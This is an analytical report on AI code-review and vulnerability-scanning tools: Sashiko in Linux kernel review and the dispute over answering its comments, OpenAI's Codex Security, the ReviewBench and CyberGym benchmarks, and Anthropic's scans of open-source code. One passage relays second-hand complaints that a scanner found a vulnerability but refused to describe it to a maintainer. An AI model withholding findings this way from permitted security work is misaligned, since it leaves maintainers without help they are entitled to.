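The arithmetic mostly supports this. Suppose a comment takes half an hour to check. If half of the comments are right, finding each real problem takes an hour of checking, and if only a third are right, it takes an hour and a half. Either is much less work than reproducing, tracing and fixing a serious bug after it reaches users. The same isn't true of trivial comments, because even a correct one saves almost no work.

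There is also a case for requiring replies rather than just encouraging them. Wu and colleagues found that developers answered only about a fifth of Sashiko's emails, and a warning can't prevent a bug if nobody reads it. The patch's author can usually check a comment with the least effort, since the code is still fresh in their mind and nothing else depends on it yet.

Morton backed this up by counting the emails in which he had pointed authors to Sashiko's reviews. In 22 cases the author agreed to change the patch, in 2 the author saw no need, and in 1 the answer was unclear. A few more authors wanted to change other code instead, and 10 to 15 had not replied. Stoakes, answering on 24 March 2026, put the total at 35, so authors agreed to change the patch in 63% of cases, which is the source of the figure of about 60%. The sample is not neutral, because Morton picked which reviews to raise,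 and authors who want their patches merged have a reason to change them when the person who merges them asks.

### Why Stoakes and others objected

Stoakes accepted that Sashiko was useful, and already used it to help review other people's patches, but objected to the burden of proof that Morton's condition put on patch authors. Under that condition, a comment counted against a patch until the author had dealt with it. Stoakes found about half of the individual comments valid and did not want to explain every time why the other half were wrong.

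In a second mail that day, to Sashiko's developer Roman Gushchin, Stoakes wrote that Sashiko can keep producing comments for as long as somebody pays for the tokens, while each comment takes a person's time. Human reviewers also have limited time, so they must choose what to raise, and in Stoakes's experience those who stay around become more accurate. Many kernel developers have employers (Stoakes posted under Oracle's name), but that doesn't give them more hours. Stoakes had just worked a 13-hour day to revise three patch series.

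Sub-maintainers, who each look after a part of memory management, would have to do much of the extra work. Some comments are so complicated that only an expert can tell whether they matter. Stoakes also asked what would happen if Sashiko contradicted a human reviewer, or if a second run on the same code produced new comments. If each run had an even chance of producing a mistaken comment on a flawless series, one such series in eight would get mistaken comments on all of its first three runs. Morton's condition did let authors refute a comment instead of changing the code, and Gushchin planned to give Sashiko access to earlier versions and the discussion around them. Both would shorten the cycle, but someone would still have to write the refutations.

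The demand that Sashiko be able to process a series was harder to defend, because authors had no sensible way to meet it. Sashiko has to apply a patch to a copy of the kernel before reviewing it. It tried several versions of the kernel in turn, but at the time it couldn't first remove an older version of the same patches. If Morton had already applied version 1, version 2 could fail. Two of the three series that Stoakes had revised failed in Sashiko, even though they applied cleanly to the memory-management code.

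Pedro Falcato, another developer in the thread, found it "almost insulting" that the process would require an AI review when it didn't require a review from the human experts on the code. Morton replied that very little unreviewed code got through. Stoakes then counted the patches from Linux 6.15 up to the unfinished 7.0, leaving out one component with a single maintainer. Of 1,358 patches, 229 (17%) had gone in without a sub-maintainer's approval, even counting patches written by sub-maintainers as approved. The share had fallen from 29% in 6.15 to 7% in 7.0, so Morton's description was more accurate for 7.0 than for the whole period.

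Mike Rapoport, a memory-management developer, noted that if having fewer bugs is worth slowing down for, then waiting for human review must be worthwhile too. Human reviewers also notice when code will be hard to maintain, which Rapoport thought language models could not do. Morton could have answered that an AI review arrives within hours, whereas waiting for a busy expert may delay a good patch for weeks. But that speed is only a reason to require the AI review, not to require an answer to it, because answering also takes an expert's time.

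"Don't add bugs" isn't enough to settle the dispute. Stoakes compared it to a national speed limit of 5 mph, which would save lives but also have other effects. Nobody was proposing a second full round of human review, although that would also find more bugs.

The two sides disagreed less on substance than their tone suggests. Stoakes proposed that sub-maintainers use Sashiko as a tool and consider only critical and high-severity findings, provided these were valid and quick to check. Gushchin, who also works on memory management, thought it unreasonable to demand answers to everything a language model raises but reasonable to expect authors to address critical and high-severity concerns. Focusing on these findings makes more sense than Morton's blanket condition, because they are the most likely to be worth the time. The two sides still disagreed about who could dismiss a comment and whether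 that person had to give a reason.

### How the requirement became an expectation

Some developers treated Morton's condition as a rule, although it did not formally become one. SeongJae Park (2026), in *[PATCH 0/2] Docs/admin-guide/mm/damon*, forwarded Sashiko's comments to the mailing list and answered them there, explaining that Morton would otherwise have to ask. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, asked why people couldn't just look at Sashiko's website. Park replied that switching to a browser is cumbersome for someone who works in email, an answer Morton quoted on 30 March 2026.

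In April 2026, the dispute was over who should get Sashiko's emails. David Hildenbrand wrote on 24 April that he wanted authors to know about the reports but worried that sending them to the mailing list forces people to reply in public. Yosry Ahmed argued in the same exchange that other reviewers should see them, since Sashiko may be right when the author isn't convinced. Both concerns are reasonable, because a public email brings in a second opinion but also puts pressure on the author to respond, even if no rule requires it.

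In May 2026, Yury Norov had a patch series based on a branch that Sashiko didn't try. Morton advised moving the series to one that it did. Norov asked whether Sashiko was now mandatory, since the documentation didn't mention it. Morton replied on 28 May that he knew of no team that had made it mandatory, "but boy it's helpful". Norov was free to decline, but a review tool's list of branches had become a reason to move a patch series.

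### What Torvalds settled in July

The wider argument about AI in the kernel came to a head in July 2026, in a thread titled "Linking Patchwork with Sashiko?" (inari, *Official Linux position on LLM usage in kernel development*). Patchwork is a website that maintainers use to track patches. Willison (2026) reproduces the main part of Linus Torvalds's statement. Torvalds wrote that "Linux is not one of those anti-AI projects" and that those who object can fork the code (start their own version of it) or walk away. He considered it settled that AI is a useful tool.

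*Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* (Ferreira, 2026) identifies Sashiko as the trigger for the argument. Torvalds's statement settled that the project would not reject such tools on principle, but it did not settle the March dispute over who must answer their reviews. Stoakes had agreed all along that Sashiko was useful, and a tool's usefulness does not by itself oblige anyone to answer it.

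Written policy changed more slowly and mostly concerned patches that people write with AI. Developers had to mark these patches with an "Assisted-by" tag, but according to Posch, the maintainers decided in October 2026 to drop that requirement. Without the tag, nobody will be able to use the kernel's history to compare how AI-assisted and other patches fare in review. The comparison would have been rough anyway, because the tag depended on developers being honest.

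The networking maintainers added a second company's models to their review process. Posch reports that the budget Jakub Kicinski secured from Meta also covers writing and editing commit messages. Sashiko checks code partly against the commit message, so where both are in use, one company's model may be checking a patch against text from another company's model.

Clear rules can also protect the people who have to follow them. In July, Corbet, who edits LWN, highlighted kernel developer Lyude Paul's point that written guidelines may be the only thing that lets people who need their jobs contribute responsibly without trouble from their employers. Paul was writing about the use of AI tools in general, but the point also applies to reviews. An engineer under pressure to deliver could cite a rule on which comments need an answer to justify spending time on them or leaving trivial ones alone.

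### The SquashFS patches

By November, AI-driven fixes were so common that Torvalds (2026) proposed in *Linux 7.4-rc2* to take them for granted and stop mentioning them. Phillip Lougher, who wrote and maintains SquashFS, received a series of AI-generated reports about its code and responded with 23 patches. Lougher (2026) explains in the thread *Squashfs: fix a lot of AI issues and AI style issues* that four of them directly fixed problems AI had reported, while the rest came from reading and testing the code by hand.

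Many of these problems were real. Thirteen of the patches came with reproducers that showed how to exploit the faults. In some cases an attacker could alter a file system so that unprivileged users could read files they shouldn't. Three of the thirteen stopped the code from reserving up to 64 MiB of memory at a time. AI had found only a few of the problems itself, but its reports had prompted the search that found the others. A count of AI's correct findings would not include that benefit.

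The difficulties came with the reviews of the fixes. On 23 November Morton sent Lougher a further review by Anthropic's Claude Fable. According to OpenNET, the review had found a real bug, in which a function would use a null pointer if debugging output was on. Morton fixed it himself and described most of the other comments as optional. They included a criticism of the block-size check that Lougher had added on Sashiko's recommendation, and an objection that the new code would reject disk images with padding between certain tables. Lougher replied that the format had not allowed such padding since its creation in 2002.

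Human reviewers added to the problem. To avoid warnings from the AI, Lougher had stored some sizes in 16-bit variables, which can't hold a number above 65,535. He explained that with 32-bit variables, the AI assumes the value could be as large as the type allows, about 4.3 billion, and warns that a calculation may overflow. That assumption is sensible for an unchecked number from a disk image, but not for one that the code has already limited. The developer David Laight criticised the 16-bit variables as "a recipe for disaster", because C widens them for each calculation and cuts the result back afterwards. Lougher called the revisions "an endless cycle of changes which get nowhere".

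Stoakes had predicted both problems in March, when he asked about contradictions between Sashiko and human reviewers and about patches that never reach a final version. The cause is partly technical, since the two AI reviewers worked separately and neither could overrule the other. A project can fix that by naming someone to decide which of two conflicting comments to follow. The obvious person here was Lougher, who had designed the format.

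OpenNET reports that Lougher accused Morton of four weeks of harassment, asked him to stop handling SquashFS changes and nearly quit as maintainer, but decided to stay because leaving would mean that Morton had won. This is Lougher's account. AI produced the contradictory comments, but Morton chose to run a second model and forward its whole list instead of just the one bug. A maintainer on better terms with Morton might have ignored the optional comments. It is hard to know whether the two would have clashed anyway, and one near-resignation is weak evidence of how maintainers generally respond to AI reviews.

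Morton's response was more flexible than the March condition. He agreed that having to post patches publicly to get a Sashiko review was awkward, and he took Lougher's next version into two testing branches even though Lougher had called it interim.

### Dependence on Google and on the prompt writers

Sashiko's public service depends on Google for money and models. If Morton's condition had stood, an outage or a budget cut at Google could have held up correct memory-management patches. A new model could also have changed how much work patch authors had to do without any kernel developer deciding on the change. As long as Sashiko is advisory, losing the service would only mean missing the bugs it would have caught. That is a strong reason to keep it advisory, however accurate it is.

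The dependence already affects how people work. Private reviews would spare authors much of the public criticism that Hildenbrand worried about, but Google's costs and the fear of abuse make them hard to offer, even if the kernel community agrees they are a good idea. Sashiko's code is open, so another sponsor could take over, but it would have to pay for the reviews, and someone would have to test the new model's accuracy. Meta's funding for the networking reviews makes the kernel less dependent on one company, but it still depends on sponsors.

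DeVault's broader objection, in *AI in Linux*, is that adopting these tools lends Linux's influence to the companies that make them, which can cite Torvalds's support in boardrooms and when lobbying governments. This objection would hold even if Sashiko never made a mistake.

A few people also have a lot of influence through the prompts. Gushchin wants each subsystem to write its expectations into them, because what is acceptable in one part of the kernel can be bad practice in another. Sashiko builds on a set of prompts in Chris Mason's own repository. In a mail of 3 April 2026, Mason described the set's subsystem guides as mostly AI-generated. Mason expected reviewers to find errors in the guides but thought they were not wrong enough to be useless. An error in a guide can do more harm than an error in one review. If a guide contains the false claim that callers always hold a certain lock,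 Sashiko may miss the same kind of bug in every patch to that subsystem.

Keeping the prompts in the kernel's own source tree would give subsystem maintainers control of them. Changes would go through ordinary review, and a patch that altered a locking rule could update the prompts at the same time. But Theodore Ts'o, a veteran kernel developer, warned in the same discussion that the copyright status of AI-generated text is unclear, which matters more once the text is part of the kernel's documentation. Stoakes strongly opposed AI-written documentation and had recently rejected some. LWN reported in August 2025 that Vlastimil Babka had objected to an earlier proposal to add configuration files for AI coding assistants, because he feared developers would take the files as official approval and assume that the assistants would get everything right.

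To avoid the copyright problem, Ts'o suggested having a model list what the documentation leaves out and a person then write the missing text from scratch. That would also partly address Rapoport's complaint that the memory-management process is "tribal knowledge" and should be written down. People could read the same documents as the model, and newcomers would probably find them more useful than the model would.

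### What newcomers learn from reviewing

Gushchin hopes that Sashiko will eventually catch mechanical bugs, so that maintainers can think about the direction of the code rather than check every error path. But new reviewers who can't yet judge a design can still check error paths, such as what happens when a memory allocation fails, and they learn how the code works by doing so. They have less reason to do this if Sashiko has already posted the answer.

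LWN readers also discussed whether anyone learns from answering Sashiko's false positives. pbonzini (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?*, compared them to the questions that human maintainers ask. Another reader, pm215, replied that answering a human's mistaken question teaches that person something, while nobody benefits from answering a machine's. pbonzini thought this went too far, since a mistaken report can show that the code needs a comment. calvinowens (2026), in *Neat*, often found rejecting false positives instructive, but could see why someone short of time would disagree. Patch authors can therefore learn from Sashiko's mistakes, but the junior reviewer who would otherwise have asked the question misses the chance to learn from the answer.

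An experienced developer can dismiss a mistaken comment, but Stoakes worried that a newcomer would keep reworking a patch to satisfy it until a reviewer had to step in. Requiring authors to answer every comment would make this worse, because newcomers are the least able to refute one "convincingly". Private reviews wouldn't help much if the author can't tell which comments are wrong, but having a named person to ask would.

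The kernel has few such people. Of the commits that Morton handled from Linux 6.15 onwards with at least one approval, Hildenbrand approved 21% and Stoakes 16%, more than anyone else. Goodtech's *Noyau Linux* reports that Stoakes gave up several memory-management reviewing roles in November 2026. The reason was the flood of poor AI-written patches, not Sashiko's reviews. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* also mentions the shortage of reviewers.

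Nobody has yet measured whether fewer newcomers take up reviewing where Sashiko is active. A rough check is possible because the kernel's commit messages record approvals under the reviewer's name. Someone could count first-time reviewers in each release and compare subsystems that opted in early with those that held back. Many newcomers presumably start by asking informal questions on the mailing lists, which would be harder to count.

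## OpenAI's Codex Security and the benchmarks for code-scanning agents

Outsiders can read and check Sashiko's reviews. Codex Security, OpenAI's commercial scanner, works mostly inside customers' accounts, so what the public knows about its accuracy comes largely from OpenAI. Two public benchmarks, GitHub's ReviewBench and CyberGym from the University of California, Berkeley, also measure how well such agents find flaws. The leading scores range from 26% to 92%, mainly because the benchmarks set very different tasks.

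### From Aardvark to Codex Security

OpenAI announced Codex Security in October 2025 under the name Aardvark, tried it with a small group of customers and renamed it in March 2026. In late October 2026 OpenAI still described it as a research preview, open to subscribers on ChatGPT's Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans and billed by the token. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI Codex Security Cloud reviews new GitHub commits* that the company had expanded the service's always-on review of new commits a month earlier. The command-line version is open source, but Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* that OpenAI kept control of the scanner, so users still need access from OpenAI to run a scan.

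Suppose an online shop connects its repository to the agent. The agent reads the whole codebase, writes a threat model that treats each customer's invoices as private, and scans earlier commits for existing flaws. A week later, a developer adds a page for downloading an invoice by its number. The agent compares the commit with the threat model and the rest of the repository, and finds that the new page never checks who owns the invoice, although similar pages do. In a sandbox, it logs in as one customer and requests another's invoice. If the request succeeds, the agent reports the flaw with the evidence and proposes a patch that adds the check. A developer then decides whether to merge the patch.

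The sandbox test needs a working copy of the application. OpenAI says validation produces fewer false positives when the customer sets up an environment tailored to the project, which a small volunteer team may not have time to do. To check a patch, the agent tries to write a regression test that fails before the fix and passes afterwards. If it can't do this safely, it records what remains unproven, according to OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak*. A passing test shows only that the patch blocks one attack, and attackers may be able to exploit the same flaw in other ways.

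When a user changes the severity of a finding, Codex Security can use the change to refine the threat model for later scans. This should help if the original rating was wrong, but if a maintainer lowers a rating just to clear the queue, later scans may give too little weight to similar flaws.

Developers can also ask for a security review inside a GitHub pull request, or set one to run after every push. OpenAI warns that findings posted there are as visible as the pull request, which in an open-source project usually means anyone can read them. This does little harm if the flaw is in the proposed change, since the change hasn't reached users yet. But if the agent comments on a flaw in the existing code, attackers can read about it at the same time as the maintainers.

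### What 1.2 million commits produced

At the March launch, OpenAI reported that the agent had scanned more than 1.2 million commits in beta customers' repositories over the previous 30 days. It produced 792 critical findings and 10,561 high-severity ones, or about 0.066 and 0.88 per 100 commits. At those rates, a project with 200 commits a month would get roughly two high-severity findings a month and a critical one every seven or eight months. A volunteer could keep up with that, although the first scan of a project's history might produce many findings at once.

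OpenAI presents the low rate of critical findings as a sign that the agent finds serious problems "while minimizing noise to reviewers". At that rate, even if every critical finding had been wrong, the agent would have raised false critical alarms on at most about one commit in 1,500.

But the rate doesn't show how many of the 792 critical findings were right, or how many critical flaws the agent missed. If one commit in 10,000 contained a critical flaw, there would have been about 120 to find, and at most 15% of the findings could have been right. If one in 1,000 did, there would have been about 1,200, and the agent would have missed at least a third of them.

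The scans reported 0.95 critical or high-severity findings per 100 commits. That seems high, because only 1.2% of commits in OpenAI's own testing introduced bugs of any kind, and most bugs are not serious vulnerabilities. The beta customers' code may have been unusually weak, or the scans may have also found older flaws near the changed lines. Many of the findings may also have been wrong or rated too highly.

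By June, Codex Security had scanned over 30 million commits in more than 30,000 codebases, according to *Daybreak* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of a wider security programme. People had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and the system had automatically classed over 500,000 as fixed. The smaller number is better evidence because a person presumably looked at each of those findings. Depending on how the automatic check works, it might count a finding as fixed when somebody deleted the code for another reason or when a later scan missed the flaw. OpenAI didn't give the total number of findings, so neither figure shows what share customers fixed.

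### A fall of more than half

OpenAI also reported in March that false positive rates had fallen by more than 50% across all repositories during the beta. It did not give the rates before and after, and did not make clear whether it meant the share of findings that are false or the false-alarm rate on clean code. Halving the false-alarm rate while finding as many real flaws as before would halve the number of false findings but reduce their share of all findings by less than half.

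| Share of findings that were false at the start | After halving that share | After halving the number of false findings |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 67% |
| 40% | 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 5% | 5% |

So a fall of exactly half could describe an agent whose findings are mostly wrong or one that is nearly always right. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a study by the security company Forescout in which researchers spent about 80 hours validating 312 candidate flaws in networking software and confirmed 99. At that pace, about 15 minutes per candidate, a maintainer checking 100 findings would spend ten hours on false ones if 40% were false, and little more than an hour if 5% were.

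The relative figure does show that OpenAI was improving the agent, and a beta customer who had kept a record of false findings could have checked the improvement against their own experience. But a maintainer deciding whether to sign up needs the current level of false findings, preferably for similar projects.

OpenAI published its 92% recall figure in October 2025 and the fall in false positives in March 2026, so the two figures describe different versions of the agent. Recall often falls when an agent reports fewer doubtful findings, but the published figures don't show whether it fell, stayed the same or improved between these versions.

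OpenAI gave no starting level for its other two improvements either. Findings with exaggerated severity fell by more than 90%. In one case, repeated scans of the same repositories cut "noise" by 84%, but OpenAI did not define noise and likely chose a favorable case to publish.

### The golden repositories

OpenAI measured the 92% recall on repositories it called "golden", which held both known and planted flaws. It didn't publish the repositories, the number of flaws or the share that were planted.

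The number of flaws determines how precise the result is. If there were 50 and the agent found 46, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 81% to 97%. With 500 flaws and the same detection rate, it would run from about 89% to 94%.

The share of planted flaws could matter even more. If nine in ten were planted and the agent found all of those, a score of 92% would mean it had found only one in five of the natural ones. That is an extreme case, but with a half-and-half mix, recall on natural flaws could still be as low as 84%. Planted flaws may be easier to find because whoever adds them has a recognisable kind of mistake in mind. The problem is probably worse when a language model plants them, since another model may easily spot the same kinds of mistake. DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* describes a test in which Qodo, a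 company that sells code review tools, had a model insert bugs into 100 real pull requests.

Test sets are worth keeping secret because later models could otherwise learn the answers in training. OpenAI could have kept its set secret and still published the number of flaws in it, separate scores for natural and planted flaws, and the number of false alarms in the same test. It could also have let an outside laboratory run the test.

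### Help for open-source projects

OpenAI has been scanning open-source projects it relies on and reporting serious flaws to their maintainers. By March 2026 this had led to 14 CVEs, two of which others had also reported. OpenAI's examples include an off-by-one memory error in GnuTLS, a library for encrypted connections, and a way around two-factor login in Gogs, a program for hosting repositories. These findings are better evidence than benchmark results that the agent can find new flaws in widely used code, but they don't show how many it misses.

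Maintainers can also apply to use the agent themselves. OpenAI's *Codex for Open Source* offers credits for its models and six months of ChatGPT Pro. Core maintainers with write access to their repository can also get Codex Security, subject to further conditions. Six months is long enough to work through a backlog, but new commits will keep arriving after that. A project that relies on the scans will then need an extension, another sponsor or its own money.

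Maintainers may also have trouble getting full access. *OpenAI Open-Sourced Its Security Scanner*, a personal blog post, relays complaints that the model sometimes finds a vulnerability but refuses to describe it, because its safeguards classify the description as help for an attacker. OpenAI has an approval scheme that reduces these refusals, but one maintainer reportedly applied twice and got no answer. These reports are second-hand, and the problem may be rare. But for a maintainer, a flaw that the agent finds and won't describe is little better than one it misses, and a benchmark run with full access wouldn't reveal these refusals.

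OpenAI's largest effort for open source is Patch the Planet, which it started in June 2026 with the security firm Trail of Bits. Security engineers review findings before maintainers see them, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* describes the standard arrangement, in which an engineer spends a week on a project's code and submits fixes as well as reports. Early participants included Go, Python and curl. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported 64 pull requests and 37 merged patches from the first sprint. The team had also filed 51 public issues, 19 of which were already closed with a fix.

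By early October, OpenAI's *Daybreak* page listed 41 projects, 858 findings and 263 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 143. That is 54% of the patches, and about one accepted patch for every six findings. Neither ratio measures precision, because OpenAI counts findings that still need validation, some patches were probably waiting for review, and one patch can fix several flaws. Even with paid engineers writing the fixes, there were more than three findings for every finished patch.

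OpenAI has since promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its security tools over six months. Open-source maintainers can register interest, alongside local governments, community banks and others. More scanning will presumably produce more findings, but the subsidy doesn't pay maintainers for the time they spend dealing with them. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers had added more than 90% of the year's new code.

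### ReviewBench

GitHub published ReviewBench in October 2026 to test agents that review pull requests. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes the benchmark as built on representative pull requests from GitHub, with "multi-source ground truth" and calibrated evaluation. The ground truth is the list of real issues that GitHub checks an agent's comments against. Using several sources is sensible because a list taken only from human review comments would omit any issue the reviewers missed. Calibration usually means checking an automatic judge against human decisions, which matters because two comments can describe the same bug in different words.

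The benchmark has 219 proposed changes from open-source projects. The leaderboard had 28 entries when Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes notes on software, queried it on 11 October. The first entry was the Balanced version of GitHub's Copilot Code Review. Its comments were right 87.8% of the time, but it found only 26% of the confirmed issues.

Scores for the most serious bugs are much higher. In a later test that Pogorelec describes, GitHub allowed $3 per review and combined the findings of two models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Together they caught 66.2% of critical bugs, while the best single-model setup caught 61.3%, a fairly small gap of about five percentage points.

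GitHub used these results and live experiments to design three versions of its reviewer. In Lite, four reviewers vote on each finding, so the vote can discard a bug that only one of them finds. Balanced and Max use an extra reviewer that checks the findings and can open other files. In one case, this reviewer dropped a warning about a crash because another file already handled the missing data.

| Version | Reviewers | Estimated share of issues caught | Median cost per review | Median time |
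|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | 4, by vote | 57% | $0.19 | about 4 minutes |
| Balanced | 3 and a checker | 61% | $1.18 | about 4 minutes |
| Max | 8 and a checker | 67% | $7.90 | 12 minutes |

If each pull request contained one real issue, moving from Lite to Balanced would cost about $25 for each extra issue caught, and moving from Balanced to Max would cost about $112. These estimates are rough because GitHub tested Max on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft, but tested Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, including external ones. Catching a critical vulnerability is easily worth $112 but catching a badly named variable is not, and an average catch rate doesn't distinguish between them.

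Balanced caught 26% of issues with 87.8% precision on the October leaderboard, and an estimated 61% with 75% precision in GitHub's later experiments. GitHub had updated the product in between, which may explain part of the difference. But the later estimate has to rely on an incomplete list of the issues in live pull requests, and issues that every reviewer missed are the most likely to be missing from it. Balanced's recall on all issues is therefore probably below 61%.

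### A benchmark from a company that sells reviewers

GitHub sells Copilot, chose the pull requests in ReviewBench and ranked Copilot first. It also used the benchmark to develop Copilot, which favours Copilot even if everyone involved is honest, because GitHub's engineers can keep adjusting it until it does well on those 219 pull requests. A competitor may have tuned its tool to a different idea of what deserves a comment.

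Other tests have ranked Copilot lower. Morph's *GitHub Copilot Code Review* (2026), a guide from another company that sells tools for developers, put it ninth on a different leaderboard in the spring, with 56.5% precision and 36.7% recall, which works out to an F1 score of 0.445. Copilot's October ReviewBench result put it first with a lower F1 score, about 0.40 by the same calculation, so scores from different benchmarks can't go into one ranking.

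In a more striking example from DeepSource, which also sells code review, Greptile reported that its tool caught 82% of the bugs in its own test, but the tool caught only 45% when its competitor Augment Code ran an evaluation on the same five repositories. Greptile's test had only 50 bugs, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap that wide. The two tests probably also differed in some other way, such as the settings or what counted as a correct comment.

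The 26% recall is still useful information. A company has little reason to exaggerate how many issues its own product misses, so the low recall is more believable than the first-place ranking. GitHub also calls ReviewBench an open benchmark and includes other companies' tools. The best remedy would be for someone who sells none of these tools to repeat the test on a new set of pull requests that they choose themselves.

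### CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can prove that a known vulnerability exists. It contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 projects, collected from the records of OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software. For each one, the agent receives the code as it was before the fix and a description of the flaw, typically about 24 words long, and must write an input that makes the program fail. Half of the codebases have more than 387,000 lines, so this can take a lot of searching even with a description.

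The marking is automatic. The researchers build the program with sanitizers, checks that stop it when it misuses memory, and run the agent's input on the versions before and after the fix. The agent succeeds only if the old version crashes and the fixed one doesn't, which shows that its input triggered the right flaw. This test is much less open to argument than judging whether a review comment was useful.

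Without extended reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did best, completing 17.9% of the tasks. With extended reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 22.0% of a sample of 300 tasks. About a year later, in June 2026, OpenAI reported scores of 81.8% for GPT-5.5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for approved security work.

Training data could explain part of the rise, since the flaws' descriptions and fixes are public. Wang and colleagues compared each model's scores on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ended, and found no statistically significant difference for four models. GPT-4.1 scored 9.7% on the older flaws and 5.6% on the newer ones, but there were only 142 newer ones, so the gap could easily be chance. The check would be hard to repeat for GPT-5.5, because the newest flaw in the set dates from April 2025 and a model released in 2026 was probably trained on later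 text.

The description makes the task much easier than monitoring a repository. GPT-4.1 succeeded on about 9% of the tasks with the description and 3.5% without it. The 3.5% figure understates its general ability to find flaws, because the agent might find a different vulnerability from the one in the test. When the researchers gave agents the latest code of 431 projects and no hints, GPT-5 produced 56 crashes, and people confirmed 22 distinct new vulnerabilities from them. GPT-4.1 found seven vulnerabilities, only four of which GPT-5 also found. That small overlap is a good reason to use more than one model, as GitHub now does.

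The researchers also found new flaws by accident. Some inputs that the agents had written to trigger old flaws still crashed the patched programs. This led the researchers to 18 incomplete fixes and shows why a patch needs more than one test.

CyberGym covers mainly memory errors in C and C++, since those are what sanitizers detect. The login flaw in Gogs would not count, because it wouldn't make the program crash. The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms. An agent can try one input after another until something crashes, but a maintainer would have to read every mistaken report. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark of 920 vulnerabilities, addresses another gap by requiring agents to find the flaw, prove it and write the patch.

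### Why 92%, 26% and 85% can all be correct

| Test | What the agent receives | What it has to find or do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's golden repositories | A repository | Find known and planted vulnerabilities | 92% |
| ReviewBench, October 2026 | A proposed change | Find all confirmed issues | 26% |
| CyberGym, June 2026 | A codebase and a description of one flaw | Trigger that flaw | 85.6% |

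Differences in the kinds of defects tested probably explain much of the gap between the first two scores. Security flaws are a small part of what a good reviewer might mention, and a review agent can reasonably leave out minor issues to avoid annoying people. If a fifth of the issues in ReviewBench were critical, an agent that caught 66% of those and 16% of the rest would score 26% overall. Such an agent would be fairly good at catching critical bugs but couldn't adequately replace a full review.

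It is harder to tell how the amount of code an agent has to search affects its results. An agent reviewing one change knows roughly where to look, which should help. But a flaw may depend on code far from the changed lines, and the agent has only a few minutes and a small budget. An agent scanning a whole repository has more code to search, but usually more time. These limits on reviewing single changes may explain why Sashiko's 53.6% on single kernel commits is well below OpenAI's 92%, though the kernel bugs may also have been harder to find, since human reviewers had missed all of them.

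The 85.6% is the least useful of the three figures for a maintainer who wants to know what a monitoring agent will miss, because agents in that test were given a description of each flaw, which they won't have for an undiscovered one. The figure is more informative about validation. An agent that can usually turn a short description into a working demonstration can also check many of its own suspicions before reporting them, at least for memory errors. SEC-bench Pro measures discovery more closely, since agents have to find vulnerabilities in complex software and then demonstrate them. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 69.8% on it.

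Maintainers can roughly measure how well the agent works on their own project by running it on the commits that introduced the last 30 serious bugs, then reading every comment it makes on the next 100 pull requests. With only 30 bugs, the recall estimate would be accurate to within about 18 percentage points, and the model may have seen some of the fixes in training. But the test would use the project's own code and the maintainers' own definition of a bug, and the comments would show how much time false alarms take.

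## Anthropic's scans of open-source projects

Anthropic publishes the total number of findings from its scans of open-source code, which OpenAI has not done for Codex Security. It also publishes how many of those findings people have checked, reported and patched. Its public dashboard covers findings since 1 November 2025 by several Claude models, including Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 the company launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could secure their own software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic kept the model from the public because it thought no company yet had strong enough safeguards against misuse. By 22 May Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026).

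### How a finding reaches a maintainer

In early scans, Anthropic looked for memory errors, which are easy to confirm because they crash the program or set off a sanitizer. Claude merged duplicate crashes and ranked the rest. Anthropic's researchers validated each one and wrote the patches by hand. As the number of findings grew, the company brought in outside help.

Six security firms now do most of the checking. A firm reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real and how severe, and writes a report for the project's maintainer. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to label reports as AI-generated, to include a candidate patch where one exists, and to try to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports.

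Some maintainers ask for findings that no outside firm has checked, and Anthropic sends these directly. Its disclosure policy still describes human review as the general rule, but by November Anthropic had sent 63% of all reports without an outside firm checking them.

### The kinds of bugs it finds

About two thirds of the CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard concern memory errors. One of these errors was in NSS, the library that Firefox uses for encrypted connections. When two computers set up such a connection, they can agree on optional features called extensions. NSS had a list with room for 22 extensions but could need to store 23, so the last one could overwrite whatever came next in memory.

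A worse bug, in the encryption library wolfSSL, let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website's identity, for any site. A device that relied on wolfSSL would have accepted a fake bank page as genuine, and Anthropic says billions of devices use the library. The model also built a working attack that exploited the bug.

Other findings involve broken authorisation, where a program lets someone do more than they are permitted to. Gitea, a program for hosting repositories, lets owners create a deploy key that gives an automated system access to a single repository. A bug in Gitea's handling of large files let the holder of such a key copy data from other repositories.

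### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

The table compares the dashboard's figures on 2 November with the figures for 22 May, most of which appear in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
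| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 (6% of reports) | 629 (12% of reports) |

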